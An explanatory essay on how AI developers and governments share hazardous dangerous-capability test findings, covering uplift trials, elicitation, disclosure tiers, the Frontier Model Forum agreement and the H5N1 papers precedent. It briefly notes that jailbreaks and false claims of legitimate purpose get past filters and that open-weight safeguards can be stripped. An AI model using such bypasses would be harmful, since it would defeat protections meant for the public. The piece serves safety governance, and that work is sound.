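# Confidential channels for sharing hazardous AI test findings among developers and governments

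## What a hazardous finding is and who needs to know it

Government institutes and the companies that build advanced AI models test those models for the ability to help someone cause large-scale harm, for instance by making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon or by mounting a serious cyberattack. Some of the results are dangerous to publish, because a record of exactly how a model got an untrained person past a difficult step would also be useful to anyone else stuck at that step. A hazardous finding is a test result, or the material behind it, that could help someone cause large-scale harm if it became public.

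Withholding a hazardous finding can also do harm, because a rival company may be months away from releasing a model with the same ability, and perhaps only a weapons agency knows whether the model's advice would work. Developers and governments have therefore set up channels, standing arrangements under which named parties share findings on agreed terms of confidentiality and use. They cannot rely on the public record alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that developers publish chemical and biological results in varying detail, or withhold them entirely as too sensitive.

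### Testing a model for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability evaluation is a test of whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause large-scale harm. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), the industry non-profit through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share safety information, describes three common designs in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). The quickest is to compare a new model's scores on standard question sets with those of an older model that the developer already judged safe. Testers can also ask experts to identify the bottleneck, the step that stops most would-be attackers, and check whether the model gets people past it. The most ambitious design simulates a long stretch of the attack, which some people attempt with the model and others without it.

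In tests with human participants, testers measure uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for it, with a model than without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) sets the baseline at the documents, search engines and ordinary software that a determined person can already get. Comparing model users with people who have no internet access will produce a larger but less meaningful result. Testers use stand-ins for legal reasons as well as for safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that an experiment on the real task could break national security law or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, so researchers measure help with similar but harmless procedures.

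The following sections use one invented example. Developer A has an unreleased model. It recruits 200 people with no laboratory training, randomly splits them into two groups of 100, and gives both groups a harmless substitute for a laboratory task that a weapon-maker would have to master. The first group can use the internet, and 12 people finish. The second can use the internet and the model, and 30 finish. That is 18 more people per hundred, or two and a half times as many. A later section discusses how sure developer A can be of either figure.

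A real trial shows how ambiguous such results tend to be. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes 153 novices who worked in a laboratory for eight weeks, 77 with leading models and the internet and 76 with the internet only. The main measure was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 and 5 of the 76 did so, so the models made no detectable difference. But at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the people with models had got that far. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Developer A's invented ratio of 2.5 is near the top of that range, so it would be a strong finding, at least by the standard of models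 from mid-2025.

The trial also supports an objection to the word "uplift." *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label because it presumes an improvement that the evidence does not always support. When a message arrives with "uplift study" in the subject line, the phrase describes what someone tried to measure, and the study may have found no uplift.

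Any such number also depends on elicitation, which is testers' effort to draw out the most a model can do through prompts, tools or extra training. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers didn't do enough to draw it out. This has already been a problem in cyber testing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside groups reportedly got stronger performance from some models than the pre-release tests had by adding scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through a problem in steps).

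Safeguards cause a similar confusion. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous questions will fail a test of dangerous knowledge whether or not it has the knowledge. Testers therefore often work with versions that have weaker safeguards or none. Hong and colleagues ran their trial without the models' safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges. Developers frequently give such versions to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers also have a practical reason to use these versions, which is that safeguards fail. Researchers have got past filters by claiming a legitimate purpose, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose developer has released the trained model itself, can remove many of its protections.

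A recipient needs to know whether developer A tested the model with its safeguards on. If they were off, 30 in 100 describes what a person could do with a stolen copy or after getting round the filters. An ordinary customer whose request the model refuses would presumably do worse. A recipient who doesn't know this could easily mistake the number for a claim about the product on sale.

### The layers of a finding

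In practice, "the finding" that developer A holds consists of at least six things, which differ a good deal in how much harm they could do.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), the source of the usual vocabulary, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Because the definition includes information that might spread, each person added to a channel adds some risk even if nobody leaks. The paper distinguishes data hazards, which come from specific data such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen; idea hazards, which come from a general idea that a capable person could work out alone; and attention hazards, which come from pointing at something already public.

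| Layer | In the invented example | Worth to a defender | Worth to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The model crosses developer A's threshold for helping novices | A reason to add safeguards, or to test one's own model | A hint about which model to go after |
| Score | 12 in 100 without the model, 30 in 100 with it | The size of the problem, and a mark to measure safeguards against | An estimate of how much the model would help |
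| Method | Who took part, for how long, with which elicitation | The means to repeat the test | Ways to get more out of a model |
| Test items | The task sheet and the marking scheme | An exact comparison between models | A list of skills worth learning |
| Transcripts | What 100 people typed and what the model answered | An explanation of the score, and material for training filters | Prompts that work |
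| Harmful content | Any answer that would serve for the real task | Little, except to an agency that can check it | The instructions themselves |

Developers' safety frameworks name capabilities in advance. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes a threshold as the point at which a model may need "further assessments and/or enhanced safeguards". A developer may conclude that a model has crossed a threshold, that it has not, or that crossing could not be ruled out. The third verdict has been common. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stronger protections, it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule out that more testing would find some. OpenAI gave similar grounds for its own precautions that year. "Crossed" and "could not rule out" call for the same safeguards but support quite different beliefs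 about the model, so whoever passes on a verdict should state which it is.

Developers publish verdicts, and that is probably right, although a verdict carries some risk. Bostrom points out that showing that something is possible can be enough to prompt a capable person to pursue it. Visible secrecy can also backfire, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide something may conclude that it is valuable. A brief public notice that developer A has "withheld certain results" about one field of biology could therefore do some of the damage that the withholding was meant to prevent.

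The items in the table don't become steadily more dangerous from top to bottom. The task sheet describes a harmless procedure and would tell a stranger little. It becomes hazardous when read with a sentence elsewhere in developer A's files that connects the stand-in to the step in weapon-making it represents. The Frontier Model Forum draws a similar line in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025). It would publish task examples if they are safe, but would keep the fully specified threat model (the account of who might attack and how) and the detailed interpretation of what a stand-in result implies within trusted networks. A tester who sorts a finding by document, clearing the task sheet and restricting the transcripts, may therefore miss the sentence that makes the task sheet hazardous.

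Experts disagree most about whether to publish the method. The Frontier Model Forum reports that many of those it consulted wanted developers to publish how they enhance a model for testing, but that there was too little agreement to recommend it. Developers also differ in what they publish. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of that spring, and finds that each included some useful details that the others left out. An outsider comparing two developers' results may therefore not find the same parts of the method in both reports.

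Transcripts are the most awkward layer because the same lines are useful to both developers and attackers. Hong and colleagues used their participants' chat logs to work out why the models helped with growing cells and much less with another task. People got usable step-by-step instructions for the first task, but the models often recommended the wrong materials for the second. These details would help a developer build a filter, but they would also help an attacker learn which answers to distrust.

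Some material is confidential for commercial reasons unrelated to weapons. Bostrom lists a separate competitiveness hazard, the risk that a rival gains from what it learns, and a test set that took a year to build is a commercial asset. If developer A withholds its test items, developer B can't tell whether A is protecting the public or its own investment. It would help if the sender marked which reason applies to each layer.

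### Who holds findings and who needs them

Developer A starts with every layer of the finding. Its rivals mostly need the method. If developer B plans to release a comparable model in four months, the verdict gives B a reason to check its own model, and the method shows B how. Sharing the harmful content would only create another copy to guard. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) does not include every rival. xAI was not among its six member companies in May 2026, when NIST announced that xAI had signed a testing agreement with CAISI. The forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* sets out a plan to pilot sharing with other frontier companies.

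Government testers need the method, the test items and usually the model itself. They also have findings of their own. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that had not been released. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. An institute that has tested models from several developers can tell whether developer A's result is isolated or similar to results from other developers' models, which no developer can do alone. Whether the institute may then warn developer B depends on what it promised developer A.

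Weapons agencies are best placed to judge whether 30 successes on a harmless stand-in mean anything for a real weapon, but they often can't explain their answer. Developers may lack the data or expertise to test in highly specialised or classified areas, as the Frontier Model Forum (2025) acknowledges in a report on third-party assessment. In the United States, some of the knowledge is Restricted Data, which is information on nuclear weapon design and nuclear materials that is secret from its creation, whoever produces it. A private company could therefore, in principle, create a secret by running a test. Weapons agencies are the only recipients with a good claim to see the harmful content, because somebody has to check whether it is correct.

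A regulator needs only the verdict, the score and enough of the method to judge whether developer A did what the law or its own framework required. Allied governments may have no contract with developer A, even though their citizens will use the model and criminals in their countries may use it too. These governments depend on whichever government learned of the finding first, and that government may have agreed not to share it.

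### Sharing, reporting and responding

Arguments about these channels often go wrong because people use one word for several different functions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three of these functions.

Information sharing is continuous. Companies, researchers and governments exchange what they know in several directions, usually by choice, so that everyone learns before something goes wrong. Incident reporting begins after an event that meets a written definition. The company notifies an authority within a set period, typically because a law or an agreement obliges it to, and the purpose is oversight. Incident response takes place in real time, once someone has identified an incident. The company's technical, legal and security teams lead it, and information moves in whatever direction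 is needed to contain the harm and repair the damage.

Developer A's finding belongs under information sharing. The model is unreleased and nobody has been harmed, so there is no incident to report unless some law defines a test result as a reportable event. That could change quickly if a thief copied the model, or if developer A repeated the test on a product already on sale and got 29 in 100. The same results might then go to a regulator as part of a report and to a response team as a working document, each with its own deadline and readers.

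The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) uses the distinction to argue that taking part in a sharing forum should not by itself trigger a duty to report. It told a NIST workshop in May 2026 that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting. The FMF speaks for the companies that would have to report, and narrow duties suit them, so some suspicion is fair, but the reasoning holds up. If sending a note to another developer also started a legal reporting deadline, a company's lawyer would advise against sending it. A better objection is that a regulator could be the last to hear of a finding that several companies had discussed for weeks. The remedy for that is a separate, well-written reporting rule.

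The table below lists the main channels and what each is for, but a listed channel may see little use. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) rated the details of how members implement and use the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) agreement as unclear. Six months later, the FMF reported concrete safety improvements at member firms but gave no figures. Originator control, in the last row, means that recipients may not pass information on without the consent of the party it came from.

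| Channel | Who sends | Who receives | Voluntary? | What binds the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMF agreement | Member developers | Other member developers | Yes | Use only in nine agreed categories, all for safety or security |
| CAISI testing agreements | Developers | CAISI, with evaluators from other US agencies | Yes | The terms of each agreement |
| UK AISI testing agreements | Developers | UK AISI | Yes | The terms of each agreement |
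| Classified exchange | Developers, government testers, weapons agencies | People with the right clearance | Usually, though secrecy is not | Secrecy law, including the rules on Restricted Data |
| EU Code of Practice incident reports | Developers that signed the Code | EU AI Office | Signing is; reporting is then a commitment | EU confidentiality rules |
| Reports that a statute requires | Developers | The authority that the statute names | No | The statute's own confidentiality terms |
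| Exchange between allied governments | One state's testers or agencies | Their counterparts in an allied state | Yes | Originator control |

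## Deciding which parts of a finding to publish, share or withhold

Before a developer sends a finding through one of these channels, someone has to decide which parts can be published, which can go to a few trusted recipients, and which should stay with the people who must act on them. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a scheme for this, based on discussions with experts and the early thinking of its member companies. The scheme covers only biological tests, but most of the reasoning also applies to chemical and cyber tests.

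### Three tiers for biological tests

| Tier | What it holds | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Research question, general field, outline of the method, who took part, which models*, sample tasks*, method of analysis*, main findings*, limitations; full methods and results for public benchmarks | Anyone |
| 2. Trusted networks | Full threat models*, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results*, how testers enhanced the model* | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors, third-party facilitators |
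| 3. Private | A model's specific weaknesses*, training data, private test sets | Those who need the information for a decision, such as the model's developer, an evaluator or a national security agency |

Information in the first tier lets outsiders judge a test and build on it, and information in the second lets specialists repeat and correct it. The third tier holds material that the Frontier Model Forum considers too risky to share even with a trusted network. Information moves to a wider tier only when there is high confidence that wider circulation will do no harm. Items marked with an asterisk may change tier depending on the result.

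The scheme allows more disclosure of scores than of methods. A public report on an uplift study should state how participants with and without the model performed, because nobody can interpret the result without both and the numbers probably add little risk. The study's detailed design should stay private or within trusted networks. For a question set, the forum would publish one example with any hazardous detail, such as the name of a virus, removed. For elicitation, a developer might publish the hours its testers spent and their general approach, such as giving the model tools, and share the rest only with specialists.

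Naming the tested model is good practice unless the test reveals a weakness an attacker could exploit, because the name would then help attackers find a target. The forum makes an exception for models already released to the public, since outside security experts can then help fix the problem. It would also let details of a weakness circulate more widely after the developer has patched it, or after a set period such as 12 months. A fixed period suits a flaw in one product's filter better than it suits a transcript, because a line of questioning that works on one developer's model may also work on an open-weight model that matches its capabilities a year later.

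Some of the experts whom the Frontier Model Forum consulted want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to be able to check the claim. When a model has crossed a threshold, the developer might publish little more than an overall risk level. It isn't clear which approach suits the common verdict that tests "could not rule out" a dangerous ability. A sensible approach is to publish the scores and the size of the study, as for a claim of inability, because the developer is still asking the public to believe that its tests found no definite ability. But the developer should guard prompts that nearly worked as if the model had crossed the threshold, because they may well succeed on a slightly better model.

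The scheme does not require public reports to mark what they leave out, but the Frontier Model Forum is fairly open about its own omissions. It says in *AI-Bio Workstream* that it publishes material on AI and biological threats only after domain experts have reviewed it. It has also announced that it plans to share some tools through its channel because they are "too sensitive to release publicly".

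### What Anthropic and OpenAI printed in 2026

A system card describes a model's tests and is published by the developer when it releases the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level it calls CB-1. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model falls short of CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the experts whose scarcity holds back novel weapons of these kinds. The card has separate sections on tests run by people and on automated tests, and it names four cyber benchmarks. Anthropic also commits to noting which version it tested in each case, so readers can tell whether the safeguards were on.

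Anthropic does signal that it has withheld something. The card links to a risk report from August 2026 whose file name begins with "Redacted". In the table of contents of a risk report from early 2026, Anthropic left the line "[Appendix redacted]" between an appendix on protection levels and another on the security of model weights, the files that make up the trained model. The line shows that something is missing and roughly where it belongs, but not its subject or why it was redacted. It doesn't indicate the length either, because the next appendix begins on the same page.

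Anthropic still published enough for outsiders to assess its verdict on chemical and biological risk. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, which uses only public evidence, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. The reviewers also found a possible flaw in one automated design task. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had a two-hour limit on tool use and an allowance of one million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources and suspected that the test understated what the model could do.

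They were less sure about the tests run by people, which they thought "may involve fewer than ten experts". Neither a token allowance nor a headcount is of much use to someone who wants to make a weapon. Outsiders used the published allowance to identify a possible weakness in the test. A clear headcount would have helped them judge how far to rely on the tests run by people, with no obvious harm to security.

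OpenAI released its cyber finding in stages. In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had critical cyber capabilities. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, and published it so that the public and security specialists would know of a possible shift. In September, *Path to Astra* left further detail on the tests to the system card and said that only a group of testers would at first be able to use the model for advanced cyber work.

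OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, gives a firmer verdict than before, that Astra meets the Critical threshold. It explains in plain language that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This description helps defenders know what to prepare for without giving attackers a technique. OpenAI therefore treated the verdict, the supporting tests and the capability itself as separate releases, each with its own timing and audience.

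The card also opens with a log of later changes. OpenAI dated each change and explained most of them, including correcting some health scores and removing a chart because it might confuse readers. A developer could easily use a similar log to record what it withheld and why.

### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Virologists and the US government have already tried to divide a dangerous result into a public part and a restricted part. In late 2011 two research groups with US government funding submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu, a virus that seldom infects people but had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Both groups had produced laboratory strains that passed more easily between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin submitted to *Nature*, in Britain, and Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam submitted to *Science*, in the United States, so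 both papers crossed a border before anyone had decided what to do with them.

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an independent committee, to review the papers. The board unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and details that would let someone repeat the work. In December 2011 the Department of Health and Human Services passed this recommendation on to the authors and journals. Gottron and Shea (2012) explain in *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* that the department could only advise because it had no authority over publishers, and that it had already failed once to sway a journal over a paper with security concerns. Both journals chose to delay publication.

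When the advice was given, the government said it was setting up a way for people with a legitimate need to see the missing details. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, recalled in WGBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) that officials had led the members to expect such a system. It still did not exist when the board met again at the end of March 2012.

The official documents collected in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) show many of the obstacles. In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, where they read the full and shortened versions of the two papers under tight security. Nobody had settled who would qualify for access, who would run the system or who would be liable for a leak. People in laboratories around the world needed the details, and the participants doubted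 that so many recipients could keep them confidential. Some also pointed out that the methods were not new, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out the missing details. The group thought a restricted channel might be worth having one day, but that nobody could build one in time for these two papers.

Export controls were also an obstacle. US controls generally do not apply to research that scientists publish or intend to publish. Once an author cuts a passage to restrict it, that exemption may no longer cover the passage, and sending it to a foreign laboratory may require a licence. In a footnote to its March 2012 policy on such research, which the National Academies reprint, the US government warns that restricting publication may have consequences under export control law. WGBH reported that these laws were among the complications holding up the promised system. The Netherlands had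 its own export controls, and Fouchier said in April that they were why he had not yet sent *Science* his revised paper.

A pandemic flu agreement that WHO member states adopted in 2011 caused a further difficulty, because it links the sharing of virus samples to a share in the benefits of research on them. Gottron and Shea describe the worry that some countries would see restricted access as contrary to the agreement and become less willing to send samples. A channel for restricting access to one dangerous paper could therefore have weakened monitoring of the virus.

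At its March meeting the board reversed its position. It voted unanimously to recommend full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper, and by 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The members had seen new versions of the papers, unpublished data on the disease and a classified briefing, so the missing channel does not fully explain the reversal. The majority concluded that the revised papers did not give anyone an immediate means of doing harm, while the minority thought that Fouchier's did. The board did not explain how much weight it gave to each consideration, and outsiders could not read the classified material. *Nature* published Kawaoka's revised paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, with no details reserved for restricted readers.

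Both sides of the vote still wanted a channel, and the majority wrote that the need for one had "never been more apparent". But according to Gottron and Shea, *Nature*'s editors decided not to consider cutting key details from papers or limiting access to selected readers in future.

Such channels may still be possible for AI findings despite the failure in the flu case, since developer A has perhaps a dozen recipients in mind and many of them already have agreements with each other. But the flu case does show that a promise to build a channel later is unreliable. The export question could also come up again if developer A withholds a method and then sends it to a foreign government's testers, so its lawyers should check this before there is a finding to send.

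### The argument over publication

NTI's *Between Publishing and Perishing* describes a wide range of views on the flu papers. People at one end of the range considered the threat unacceptable and wanted to restrict access to the products and findings of all such research. Much the same arguments now apply to AI tests.

People who want more published first point to the value of outside scrutiny. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* argues that public documentation builds trust and lets third parties review methods in a science that is still developing. For example, people whom Anthropic had not chosen noticed the token allowance, a possible flaw in its design task. The usual reply is that a trusted outsider can read everything in private and publish only a conclusion. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* recommends this as a minimum,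 and cites a report in which SecureBio did it for an earlier Anthropic risk report. Private review is useful alongside publication but is a poor substitute for it, because a single reviewer follows up what seems important to that reviewer and may miss what others would notice.

Publication can also warn defenders. In 2012 the majority of the biosecurity board thought that the flu data would help laboratories watch for dangerous strains in nature. The minority replied that existing monitoring was too slow to catch such a strain before it spread, so the benefit was unlikely to come soon. Developer A can therefore ask, for each layer of its finding, who would act on it and what they would do. For example, developer B could act on the method, but a hospital could not use a transcript.

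If developer A withholds everything except its verdict, the public has to rely on the party that profits from releasing the model. Developer A can let a government institute check the verdict by sharing the withheld material privately, but this reduces the public's reliance on developer A only if the institute is free to contradict it in public. That freedom depends on the terms of their agreement, which a later section covers.

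The main argument for publishing less is that publication is permanent. Developer A can release a transcript next year if it turns out to be harmless, but it can't withdraw one it released today. Waiting has drawbacks too. H5N1 kept circulating while the journals held the papers, and developer B plans to release its own model in four months. How serious these drawbacks are depends on which layer is withheld. Withholding the verdict could leave developer B unprepared, but defenders lose almost nothing if the harmful content is withheld.

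A second concern is that a detailed report gives an attacker a plan. For the flu papers, the WHO group answered that cutting details achieves little if a skilled reader can restore them. That answer seems weaker for developer A's finding, where the worry is about people with no laboratory training, for whom a missing step is a real barrier. However, these people may now be able to ask a capable model about the missing step. Developer A can check this by giving the shortened report to a tester who has no relevant training but can use the best available model, and seeing how much of the missing material the tester recovers.

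On balance, facts about a study's size and rigor should be public unless someone can give a specific reason to withhold them. Material that would help a person carry out the harmful task should go only to recipients with a specific use for it.

### Sorting developer A's finding

The table shows how developer A might sort the six layers on that basis. It applies the forum's tiers to the invented case, with a few departures explained below.

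| Layer | Publish | Share with trusted recipients | Keep to those who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The model crossed the threshold for helping novices, in a test with its safeguards off | The full reasoning behind the verdict | Nothing further |
| Score | 12 of 100 people finished without the model, 30 of 100 with it | Results for the separate steps of the task | Which step of weapon-making the score bears on |
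| Method | Random groups, no laboratory training, what each group could use, hours spent on elicitation | The full procedure and the elicitation techniques | Techniques that defeat a particular safeguard |
| Test items | One harmless sample, if it gives no hint of the real task | The task sheet and marking scheme, for recipients who will repeat the test | The sentence that links the stand-in to a weapon |
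| Transcripts | How many there are, and that developer A is withholding them | A summary of the kinds of help the model gave | The transcripts themselves |
| Harmful content | Nothing | Nothing | The answers, for an agency that can check them |

Of the items to publish, the score is the hardest to decide on. Since the model has crossed a threshold, the Frontier Model Forum would accept a report that gave only the overall risk level. But an attacker would learn little more from a score of 30 in 100 on an unnamed task than from the risk level, while everyone else would learn how large the problem is. Developer A should state beside the score that finishing the stand-in task is not the same as making a weapon.

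Sharing the test items would also depart from the forum's default, which normally places private test sets in its third tier. The forum acknowledges, however, that evaluators may sometimes benefit from sharing them through trusted networks. Developer B needs the task sheet to repeat the test. Developer A could leave out the sentence that links the task to a weapon, but developer B would then have to trust that the test measures something important. Harmful content may also fall under classification law, discussed below.

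Timing matters because the model is unreleased. Developer A can tell developer B and the government testers immediately. It could then publish the verdict early, as OpenAI did in August, or wait until it releases the model with safeguards in place.

Developer A also has to describe what it has left out without drawing attention to one field of biology. If it writes only "redacted", it gives nothing away, but readers can't judge whether the reason is good. It could instead name the kinds of document withheld and the reasons. For example, it might write that it has withheld the task sheet and transcripts of one trial because they could help an attacker, and one question set because it is commercially valuable. Some statutes have their own rules on redaction, which a later section covers.

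Developers can withhold harmless facts as well as share hazardous ones. Suppose developer A tells developer B that two and a half times as many people finished a task with the model's help as without it, but leaves out the size of the groups. With 100 people in each group, that could be substantial evidence. With ten, it could mean that five people finished instead of two, which could easily be chance. A developer can recognize this mistake when recipients keep asking questions whose answers would not help an attacker, or when rivals routinely publish the same facts about their own tests. One remedy is to require a written reason for every cut and restore any fact that nobody can give a reason for cutting.

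The opposite mistake is to publish a hazardous method because the test result was reassuring. Suppose developer A had run the same trial on its previous model, and 13 people in 100 finished the task with the model, compared with 12 in 100 without it. That looks reassuring, so the team publishes everything, including the prompts and its explanation of why the task stands in for a step in weapon-making. The call for extra openness about claims that a model lacks a capability would encourage this. Six months later, 30 people in 100 finish with the new model. An attacker can now learn from the old report which step stops most novices and how to question a model about it.

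The team could have caught this before publication by reading the text without the score. If it would refuse to publish that text with a result of 30 in 100, it should not publish it with a result of 13 in 100. After publication, the mistake becomes apparent when prompts from the report appear in the developer's misuse monitoring. By then, developer A can add filters to its own products, but it can do nothing about the models that other companies run.

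## Sharing findings between rival developers

After developer A sorts its finding, it still has to get the part meant for trusted recipients to developer B, which plans to release a comparable model in four months. The two compete for customers, so each has reason to worry about how the other will use what it learns. The most developed answer so far is an agreement that the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025.

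### How the Frontier Model Forum agreement works

In July 2023, the Frontier Model Forum's founders gave it the job of building an information channel, so the agreement took about twenty months. According to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it spent the last year of that period settling the scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers. Anthropic had published several jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, and OpenAI had published reports on threats it had tracked. As a smaller step in the meantime, the forum helped notify researchers working on the same problems at the other companies about these publications.

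All six of the forum's member companies signed the agreement, and the forum has so far limited sharing to them. Anything they share must belong to one of three categories.

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from).
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might share who is behind an attack, the route they take, or technical traces they leave.
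- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with CBRN weapons, offensive cyberattacks and a model's ability to act autonomously.

Developer A's trial result is a capability of concern. Its files may also describe a vulnerability, in this case a technique that defeats one of its safeguards. If its security team catches someone trying to copy the unreleased model, that is a threat. It would make sense to send these as separate messages, because the people who repair filters usually don't run laboratory trials. The Frontier Model Forum says it keeps the scope narrow for a similar reason, to connect the teams that build technical solutions and send them only what they need.

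The agreement also restricts recipients to using shared information for nine purposes, all of which concern safety or security. The table shows how these purposes apply to developer A's finding, assuming both companies are members.

| Permitted use | What the forum means by it | What developer B might do |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluations | Safety and security tests, including benchmarks and deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave | Repeat the trial on its own model |
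| Safeguards | Better defenses against known attack methods | Check its filters against the kinds of question that helped A's participants |
| Monitoring and detection | Systems that spot odd behavior, unauthorized access or misuse | Look for similar runs of questions among its own users |
| Safe development of models | Safety-specific training, including artificial data that corrects a known gap | Train its model to decline that kind of coaching |
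| Vulnerability assessments | Finding and fixing weaknesses in the recipient's own systems | See whether the technique that beat A's safeguard also beats its own |
| Threat detection and security | Detection systems and intelligence about attackers | Little, unless A knows of someone trying to exploit the ability |
| Incident response | Plans and countermeasures prepared in advance | Decide what to do if users of a released model get the same help |
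| Safety research | Work that supports responsible development and independent testing | Study why the model helped with some steps and not others |
| Safety guidance | Internal policies and compliance procedures on safety | Review its own threshold for helping novices |

Developer B could not use A's elicitation techniques to build a better laboratory assistant for paying customers, or train a general model on A's transcripts to improve its performance in biology. It also could not warn A's customers away from the product during a sales call, or bring forward its own launch because it knows that A's model needs more work.

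That last restriction is hard to enforce because an executive who has read the message can't forget it. It is even harder to enforce for elicitation techniques, since prompts that draw out a dangerous skill may also draw out a useful one, and an engineer who has learned them for a safety test will still know them on the next project. Developer A can reduce the problem by asking B to share the material only with named safety staff who don't work on products, though a small company may have no such staff.

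The agreement, as the forum describes it, permits recipients to act on what they receive but doesn't require them to. Members don't have to send anything, and developer B could read the message, do nothing and release its model on schedule. The forum's public accounts also leave out several things a sender would want to know, such as the penalty for misuse, who decides whether a use was permitted and how long confidentiality lasts. The forum reports that it has built legal and technical systems for candid exchange that protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it doesn't describe them in detail. Developer A's lawyers have access to the signed text and should check it before the company sends its first message.

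Governments are not part of the agreement. If developer A wants UK AISI to know about the finding, it should tell the institute directly and not rely on developer B to pass it on.

### What to send first, and when

Developer A can wait to send the full method and the task sheet until B has named the people who would repeat the test. A's first message could ask for those names and give the verdict, the score, the general field and the hours spent on elicitation. It could also state that the safeguards were off. The message should leave out A's release date, prices and training methods. B doesn't need them, and competitors who exchange such details risk breaking antitrust law, which the next section covers.

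An early message with gaps is more useful to B than a complete one that comes late. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues worked in the laboratory for eight weeks. Developer B has about seventeen weeks before its release, so a trial of that length would leave nine weeks to recruit people, analyze the results and repair the safeguards. If A spends ten weeks polishing its report, B will have only seven weeks left, too few for such a trial. B would then have to delay the model, run a shorter test or accept A's result as a guide to its own model.

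Developer A should also ask for a reply by a certain date. Without a reply, A can't tell whether B found nothing, is still testing, or left the message unread in a shared inbox.

### The forum's first year

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, such as security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It had also used the channel to develop resources on dual-use prompts, which could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. These resources included evaluation datasets and guidance on how models should answer.

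The report has encouraging evidence on jailbreaks, which suit this kind of channel because they are short, another company can try them within minutes, and the finder loses little by sharing them. The evidence on capability findings is thinner. The forum lists them among the information it covers, but none of its specific examples is a trial result like developer A's. Sharing such a result reveals something about an unreleased product to rivals, and repeating the trial may take months, so members may well share fewer of them.

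Outsiders can't check how much members share, because the Frontier Model Forum publishes no counts. Its standing page, *FMF Information Sharing*, lists three updates, the latest from May 2026. None gives the number of items exchanged, companies that sent one, or fixes that followed. In May the forum said it aimed to share more lessons over the coming months. A count by category would reveal very little to an attacker. A small number could embarrass the forum, and the count would be easy to inflate by splitting one jailbreak collection into hundreds of entries, but even a rough figure would show whether members use the capability category at all.

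In February the forum planned a voluntary pilot with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. It also planned more secure channels with governments as needed. By May it was working to expand the arrangement to non-member companies and exploring what it could appropriately share with governments, but it gave no dates for either.

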